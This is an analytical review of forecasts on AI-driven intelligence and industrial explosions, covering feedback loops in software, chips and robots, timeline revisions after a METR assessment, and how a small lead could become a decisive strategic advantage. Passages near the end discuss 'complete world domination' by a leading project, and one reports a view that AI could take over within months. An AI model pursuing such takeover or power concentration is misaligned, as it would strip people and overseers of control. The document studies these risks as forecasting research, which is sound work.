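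Using the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the gains that engineers report, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the loop would need research productivity to grow about sevenfold a year, while the estimated gain is a little over threefold.

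They published this in September 2026 and noted that the return was increasing. The later staff polls allow a rough update. Reported uplift rose from 4 in April to 12 in October. If the index rose by 7 points in those six months, uplift grew by about 17% per point, just above the threshold. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in both polls, the exaggeration would cancel out, because only the ratio matters. But the two polls asked different people in different ways. And if research depends equally on labour and experimental compute, a threefold increase in labour raises research productivity only 1.7-fold, or 8% per point. The update therefore can't show that the loop has passed the threshold, but it suggests that an average since early 2025 may be a poor guide to the loop's present strength.

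Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. With 9% against 15%, it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But Naam argues that benchmark scores overstate ability in real research, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra infers from the same increasing difficulty that AI must already be helping enormously.

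These estimates are all below the threshold, but they imply different amounts of acceleration. If each gain in software leads to another gain 60% as large, as the ratio of 9 to 15 suggests, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the original gain. If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the required strength, as Naam estimates, the total is 1.1 to 1.25 times the original gain. The main METR estimate, under which software progresses about 2.4 times as fast, fits the stronger loop much better, while the lowest estimate fits Naam's. This comparison is loose because the series takes time to add up and the loop's strength has been changing.

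Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but wrote in September, before METR published its results for unreleased models. Those results weaken the case that nothing has changed. They don't refute the claim that the feedback loop is too weak to cause runaway acceleration, because over a single year a one-time doubling of speed would look much like the start of it. Mowshowitz reads METR as finding no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

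The loop could also accelerate while AI improves in only a limited range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine how useful AI is in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. If AI gets much better at optimising training code but not at running a business, software progress could speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy. The well-specified tasks in METR's assessment are closer to the narrow kind.

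Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how research spending breaks down, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

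## Feedback through chips, factories and robots

Estimates of whether the software loop can sustain itself assume a fixed stock of chips. Over a longer period, better AI could also design faster chips and help to build more of them, and those chips would run better AI. So a software loop too weak to keep accelerating alone might do so if hardware improved too.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. Better chips run more and better AI, which designs the next chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and operate them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better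 robots, which build more factories.

The table shows Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates of how likely each loop would be to keep accelerating on its own once AI did all the work in it, and how far it could raise effective compute before nearing physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
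| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. These odds don't account for regulation or war. The limits are also very uncertain. Current technology could provide only about 100-fold of the millionfold improvement in chips, and the rest would require chips to approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. In the past, increasing effective compute about 1,000-fold has produced one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a millionfold improvement would produce two more if the pattern held.

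A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it helps AI only once factories have printed enough of the chips. Printing as many as already exist takes about a year. If the new design doubles the speed of each chip, then after that year the old chips supply one unit of computing power and the new ones two, for a total of three. Without the new design, the total would have been two, so the design has raised total computing power by only half. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer still, because someone must build the machines and install them in factories.

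AI will probably also take over this work later than software research. Chip researchers test many of their ideas in physical experiments and pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies. This leaves AI companies with less data to train on. Chip production also needs capable robots.

Still, the returns in hardware look high. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling research labour alone would achieve less, since the inputs also included equipment, and the remaining gains may be harder to find. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design makes the process accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

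### How the loops add up

The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power. Suppose software efficiency and chip performance each grow 0.6 times as fast as the AI workforce. Neither could sustain the workforce's growth alone. But when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so together they would make the workforce grow 1.2 times as fast as before, and its growth would keep accelerating.

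*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to research across the economy. Discoveries in one sector help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

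A rough calculation shows why AI can matter even if it does only 5% of chip research. Doubling the AI workforce would then multiply total research effort by 2^0.05, an increase of about 3.5%, or a twentieth of a doubling. If each doubling of effort yields five doublings of chip performance, chips improve by a quarter of a doubling. Adding that 0.25 to a software loop with r = 0.7 gives 0.95, so another 0.05, perhaps from higher spending on chips, would bring the total to the threshold of 1. If each doubling of effort yielded only two doublings of performance, the loops would fall short.

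The six-year date deserves the same caution as other predicted singularities, because real rounds of chip-making cannot become arbitrarily short.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. As with research, the ceiling on output rises as the share of work left to people shrinks, so growth can continue if AI halves that share every year but will stall if the share stays at 10%. The result depends on how quickly AI takes over the difficult tasks, which is still uncertain.

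### Robots that build robots

The same feedback could operate across all of industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras they wear and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs. This estimate seems generous, since it assumes AI could bring most workers and firms close to the level of today's best.

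In the next stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots and factories. This works as long as the whole system can make all its own parts, even if no single robot can copy itself. The time the system takes to double in size then determines how fast it grows. Eventually, very small machines might build things much faster, just as small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but this is weak evidence about industry because fruit flies can reproduce without building industrial plants such as steelworks.

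Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its equipment and buildings. If all that value were new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could reduce this to a year or less. The second uses a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the whole stock that quickly would mean building factories in weeks, so they raise this estimate to about a year as well. They call the work a rough research note, and at one point conclude only that the first doublings would take "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

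If the number of robots doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If the growth rate also doubled after every three doublings of the population, because robots became cheaper to make, the same growth would take only 5.4 years. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

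The starting size matters just as much. If automated industry began at 0.1% of today's industrial output and doubled every year, it would reach about 3% of today's output after five years, match it after ten, and be about 1,000 times as large after twenty.

### A doubling time from production records

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a more detailed method. Governments publish tables of what each industry buys from every other. Together with data on buildings and equipment, they show how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if machines supplied all the labour. The calculation finds the largest growth rate g that satisfies

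x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the materials that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings each industry needs. With only one industry, g is whatever remains after materials and replacements, divided by the capital required. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 30 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires a dollar of capital. Then g is 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

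*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind the article, applies this to 398 American industries. The table assumes that plants run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, and that technology does not improve beyond what automation requires. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Added cost | Growth rate | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
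| None, with free labour | 0.85 a year | 10 months | 8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 10 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 12 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months | 22 years |

Industry can't grow like this today because new factories need new workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. Consumption causes the largest slowdown in the table, and its size depends on how much the machines' owners choose to reinvest. The *AI Industrial Explosion* series estimates that, before allowing for consumption, the economy could double every four to eight months if the owners also changed production methods to favour growth.

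### Factories, gears and chips

Long construction times slow this growth but don't stop it. Even if buildings tied up capital for an average of two years and equipment for six months, the economy would double in about 18 months. This estimate excludes consumption and any rise in mining costs.

Getting started takes longer because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Binder expects overall output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four years.

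Today's supply chains also suggest a slow start. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for force. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

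Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Working around the clock, ten million robots would work as many hours as about 44 million people, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. The estimate assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots building robots, so it is a better guide to the first few years than to later ones. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, which shows that rapid expansion is possible for a while.

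Advanced chips could be a tighter limit. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that chip-making might not double every year, however much money went into it, because it is complex and has long lead times. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that the industry could expand early to offset the lead times, but had not investigated this in detail. The objection is a good one, because the calculation assumes that money spent on electronics buys capacity at a steady price, and a shortage of one essential machine could delay everything that depends on it.

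The amount of computing each robot needs is also uncertain. If robot bodies and the computing needed to replace human workers both cost ten times as much as the central estimate, the doubling time rises from 11 to 18 months. But estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000, so the true cost could be far higher.

### Energy, materials and permission

Most minerals are a fairly small problem because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Even if extracting copper and similar metals took two to three times as much equipment, growth would slow very little. Oil is a bigger problem because building an economy four times the size of today's with current methods would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

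An economy running on solar power and batteries would double in about 18 months, one running on nuclear power in about 17, and one running on fossil fuels in 11 at today's extraction costs. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which the author agreed was not enough.

Energy would eventually limit the number of robots, but that limit is far away. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots using 100 watts each. If each used a kilowatt, as the *AI Industrial Explosion* series assumes, the limit would be 10^13. Reaching that from 100,000 robots would take about 27 doublings.

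Governments could stop the process much earlier. Slow permits would delay each project, although companies could apply for many sites at once. A cap on factories, power stations or robots would be much harder to work around. Binder argues that a ban would have to hold almost everywhere, because production would move to whichever places allowed it and make them rich. A ban might therefore not last, but a few years of restrictions could still matter a great deal when output might otherwise double every year.

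### Why economists expect slower growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much less from automation because the economy has "weak links", essential tasks that limit total output. If AI did tasks that account for a share s of the economy infinitely well, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, perfect automation of all cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20%.

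Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. Growth does not become infinite if even 3% of tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

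Much of the disagreement with Binder is about what happens to workers whose jobs AI takes over. Suppose people must still do 5% of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ = 0.3, automating the other 95% perfectly would raise output 3.6-fold, but the formula holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed. Binder assumes that the freed workers move to those tasks, which would let production grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Binder expects that AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. Retraining so many workers would be slow, but it is also unrealistic to assume that they would stay idle for several years.

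The two approaches also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study the whole economy, including nursing and teaching, while Binder asks how fast industry could reproduce itself. A shortage of babysitters would hold down national income without stopping robots from building factories, but a shortage of people who can repair chip-making machines might stop them.

Past rates of automation may also be a poor guide to cognitive work, given how quickly AI agents have improved at freelance projects. They may be a better guide to physical work, where robots are much less capable. Jones and Tonetti's results are therefore good evidence that partial automation brings modest growth, but weaker evidence of how soon automation will be complete.

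### If the software loop fizzles

The benefit of the hardware loops would depend on why the software loop had failed. If researchers ran short of chips for experiments, more chips would help directly. If they ran out of good ideas for software, developers could still use the new chips to train larger models and run more copies. But if AI could not do some essential part of research, the same weakness might hold back chip design. Automated factories could still grow in that case if AI could run them. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise economic growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

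Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows down, and the hardware feedback loops drive later progress. In the other, the combined feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until automated chip production speeds it up. The most powerful AI would then arrive only after years of building factories and power stations, with many companies and countries involved. Even before the speed-up, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, which is fast by ordinary standards.

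## Forecasts of how fast and how far AI would advance

In November 2026, people who had read much the same evidence disagreed about whether AI would overtake the best human experts in 2027 or a decade or more later. They disagreed partly because they were forecasting different events. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" if it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually every task. AI could reach the first milestone years before the second if AI research proved unusually easy to automate.

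Neither milestone measures what happens outside the laboratory. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a very long time to transform the world. She suggests asking, for fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, how many years' worth of progress each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the intellectual work.

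### A simulation of automated research

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought begins when a developer can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody stops for safety checks. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
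|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× to 32× | 8× |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible gain before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | 10^11 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the workforce | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden base their middle value of r on the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to count gains in capability as well as in the number of copies, then raise it to about 4 to account for better fine-tuning and tools. They then lower it to 3 because the laboratory gets no new chips for experiments, to 1.7 because it can no longer collect the easy gains at each new scale, and to 1.2 because they expect ideas to get harder to find by 2030. Each step involves judgement. Without the doubling, r would end up at about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

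The simulation gives a 57% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it compresses ten years into one. For comparison, the field took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months.

Most of the one-year result comes from the immediate speed-up, not the feedback loop. Software has recently supplied about half of AI progress, so with chips fixed, software must improve six times as fast to produce three years of overall progress in one. About 60% of the draws for the immediate speed-up are above 6, and 17% are above 20, the speed-up needed for ten years of progress in one. Those shares almost match the simulation's results, even though they assume the pace stays constant after the first day. The loop matters more over short periods, since without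 it the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21%. With the middle values, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress never gets more than about a third faster than its starting pace.

The forecast therefore depends mainly on how much a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain from 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers guessed between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5, which means software progress would go 10 times as fast. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their average rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. If the supply of chips for experiments limits progress as much as some economists expect, the true figure would be near the bottom of their range.

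### How much better software could get

The estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) comes from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24. To match human learning, AI would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

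Davidson and Houlden add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. The largest improvement is in the amount of data relative to size. By the rule developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, a brain gets far too little experience for its size, so an AI with the same ability might need 10 to 100,000 times less compute. Better teaching material could save a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Together with four smaller factors, these multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10 because some factors may overlap.

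Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this is largely guesswork. The data factor, which supplies up to five orders of magnitude, assumes that a rule found in language models also holds for brains, which may follow a quite different one. The gains would also be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level of performance rose 100-fold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no examples of much bigger gains. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would continue beyond a single tenfold improvement.

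Even the low estimate allows a great deal of progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate six orders of magnitude equal about six years of progress. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase might take a laboratory from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

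### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters relied less on estimates of r. They estimated how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people five years and AI made research five times as fast, the step would take one year.

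They expected an AI that surpassed the best human researchers to make software progress 417 times as fast, far above the top of Forethought's range, which is 32 times. This difference probably explains much of why the scenario is faster. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion at least as fast as the one in the scenario.

The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than its authors' middle estimate. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought a later date more likely than not. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was initially going at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

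Their forecasts then moved earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

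This changed within three months, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took the finding to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The earlier grades covered a much wider set of predictions, so progress can be ahead of the scenario on this measure and behind it overall.

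Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
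| Run their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 |

All five methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The last method is especially sensitive to METR's estimate because it keeps the model runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up this early, and automation tends to come quickly in those runs. If the true speed-up is 1.3-fold, the method has kept the wrong runs. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the forecast date later. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why the old model failed is highly preliminary.

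### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra derived a more extreme figure from the same evidence. What she calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

A calculation shows how compounding could produce such a date. Suppose AI took a year to double the pace of progress, and an equal gain in capability would double it again. At twice the speed, that second gain would take six months. The next would take three months and the one after it six weeks, so the pace would reach 16 times its original level ten and a half months after the first doubling. If the pattern continued without limit, all the doublings after the first would take a total of one year.

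The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of s over the past year, the same reasoning gives 1/(s − 1) years until the pace becomes infinite. The wait is one year for s = 2, about 17 months for 1.7, more than three years for 1.3, and ten years for 1.1. METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3, and AI may be responsible for only part of it. The calculation also assumes that the feedback loop stays equally strong and that improved models join the research immediately. The calculation is therefore better evidence that a short timeline is possible than that it is likely.

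### Doubts about the 2027 forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI was responsible for much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that accounting for experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of 80%. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get the part of the speed-up that came from extra experiments.

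Tadepalli also doubts that AI has multiplied researchers' speed by anywhere near the factor of 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than giving up its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was a loss of 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli converts this into a 1.3-fold uplift, approximately, and a 10–12% gain in overall progress. These estimates are probably too low for Anthropic, because OpenAI's question compared its best models with GPT-5.2 instead of with no AI. But asking what researchers would give up is still a useful check, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would give up nearly all their colleagues.

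Google DeepMind's recent models are further evidence against a decisive uplift. Within six months, Google DeepMind closed most of the gap in public models with Anthropic and OpenAI, although Tadepalli had assumed that stronger internal models would keep those two companies ahead.

The acceleration might also be a one-time change. Scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration could not be the same change that OpenAI had gone through earlier. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration. If Anthropic's had the same cause, it gives no reason to expect another doubling. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI,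 but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tom Davidson takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He considers METR's findings strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the tightest compute bottlenecks that economists have proposed, though a compute shortage could still appear later. This inference assumes that labour caused the speed-up, so Tadepalli's explanation would weaken it too.

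### Lower estimates

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about how likely a long software intelligence explosion is. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of one in the next three years.

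Erdil's forecast is sceptical only in comparison with more aggressive ones. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also expects that within a year AI will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

Surveys from before METR's assessment gave similar or lower odds of rapid acceleration. In a pilot study reported in the second International AI Safety Report, the median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure may be too low, since they have greatly underestimated AI progress before. In 2025 interviews with 25 AI researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who expect such growth may be more likely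 to join those companies.

### Which forecasts events have overtaken

Most prominent forecasts moved to earlier dates during 2026. Cotra made predictions about software engineering in January and by March thought them much too conservative. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer but now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano, who wrote the classic case for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

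So many revisions in one direction suggest that earlier forecasters gave too little weight to fast progress. They don't show that the newest dates are right, especially since many of the revisions were responses to the same report. The AI 2027 group had also moved its dates later before moving them earlier.

Expectations about the speed of takeoff have become less extreme. In 2014 Bostrom thought AI might go from human-level to superintelligent in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky had earlier considered even seconds possible. In Forethought's simulation, even thirty years of progress in one year is very unlikely without a radically new kind of AI.

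### What separates the forecasts

| Disagreement | Forecasts it separates | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether r stays above 1 | Kokotajlo and Erdil | Over 50% or 10–20% for a software explosion within three years |
| Compute for experiments | METR and Tadepalli | AI caused about 80% or less than half of Anthropic's acceleration |
| Tasks left to humans | Lifland and colleagues, and Tadepalli | Superintelligence could follow automated AI research quickly or wait for data from other fields |
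| Distance to physical and practical limits | Forethought, and Erdil and Barnett | Software could improve at least a millionfold or only about tenfold |

Tadepalli is undecided about the third row, but points out that METR's evidence does not bear on it. An AI could surpass every human at AI research and still lack the data to match the best lawyers or surgeons. Lifland and colleagues think closing the remaining gap would take more AI research, which a superhuman AI researcher would do quickly.

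The second disagreement should be the easiest to settle. If Anthropic's progress kept accelerating in a year when its experimental compute grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong. If progress slowed when the extra chips stopped coming, the apparent feedback loop behind the 2027 forecasts would have been the effect of a larger computing budget. Anthropic already has most of the figures needed to check this for the past year.

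## How a small lead could become decisive

Whether a head start in AI would put one company or country in control depends largely on how long the leader is the only one making rapid progress and how quickly others can copy it.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom (2014), quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that would be enough for "complete world domination". Someone could have this advantage and still not dominate the world, because they might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

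This is a much higher standard than being ahead. A market leader still has to obey governments. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, for example, but the US government can forbid it to sell them to China. A temporary military edge lets a country beat a particular enemy. A hegemon, such as the United States after the Cold War, has more influence than any other state but could not defeat all the others together.

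In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares military strength using chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage gives about a 90% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939. But a decisive advantage depends on strength relative to the rest of the world combined, and Kokotajlo guesses that the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker by that measure in 1941, which would have given them roughly a 15% chance of winning.

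The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test of whether a lead can become decisive. From July 1945 to August 1949, no other country had the bomb. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. The monopoly also didn't keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of West Berlin. American leaders never tried to conquer the world with it, and the stockpile was growing quickly by the end, so this history doesn't prove that the advantage was too small to be decisive. Still, it looks more like a temporary military edge than a decisive one, though it might have become decisive if it had lasted longer.

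### From four months to forty

Suppose two developers are both progressing at today's pace, and one is four months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to make the leader's progress ten times as fast. The rival needs four more months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes 4 × 10 = 40 months of progress. That is about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the leading models of July 2026.

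Once the rival also speeds up tenfold, it can cover those 40 months of progress in four months. The lead in calendar time is therefore the same as before, but the gap in quality between the leader's systems and the rival's at any given moment is wider.

The example assumes that the rival gets no faster before it reaches the leader's starting point, learns nothing from the leader, and then accelerates just as sharply. Changing the first two assumptions makes a large difference:

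| What the rival does | Lead, in months of progress at today's pace | Lead in calendar time once both are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps today's pace until it reaches the leader's starting point | 40 | 4 months |
| Works at twice today's pace until then | 20 | 2 months |
| Copies each of the leader's advances after one month | 10 | 1 month |
| Speeds up tenfold on the same day as the leader | 4 | 12 days |

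The last row could apply if the leader sold access to its AI researcher as soon as it had one. A rival with too few chips to run many AI researchers would do worse than the first row shows, because it would not reach the tenfold pace.

An instant jump to ten times the pace is also unrealistic. By Chan and colleagues' numbers, a fully automated laboratory would take about 17 months to reach that pace. If two laboratories followed this path four months apart, the leader's advantage in software efficiency would grow from just under twofold to about 18-fold. An 18-fold advantage equals about 19 months of progress at today's pace, roughly half the lead that a sudden acceleration would give.

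Human reactions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century replayed ten times as fast, with the first atomic bomb falling on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. At that speed, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months. The United States would have had less time to exploit it, but the Soviet government would also have had only five months to notice, decide on a response and build a bomb.

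### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo wrote the 2019 essay in reply to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady progress spread among many competitors and none far enough ahead to dominate. He accepts Christiano's suggestion that AI might be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argues that there would still be at least a 30% chance of one project gaining a decisive advantage.

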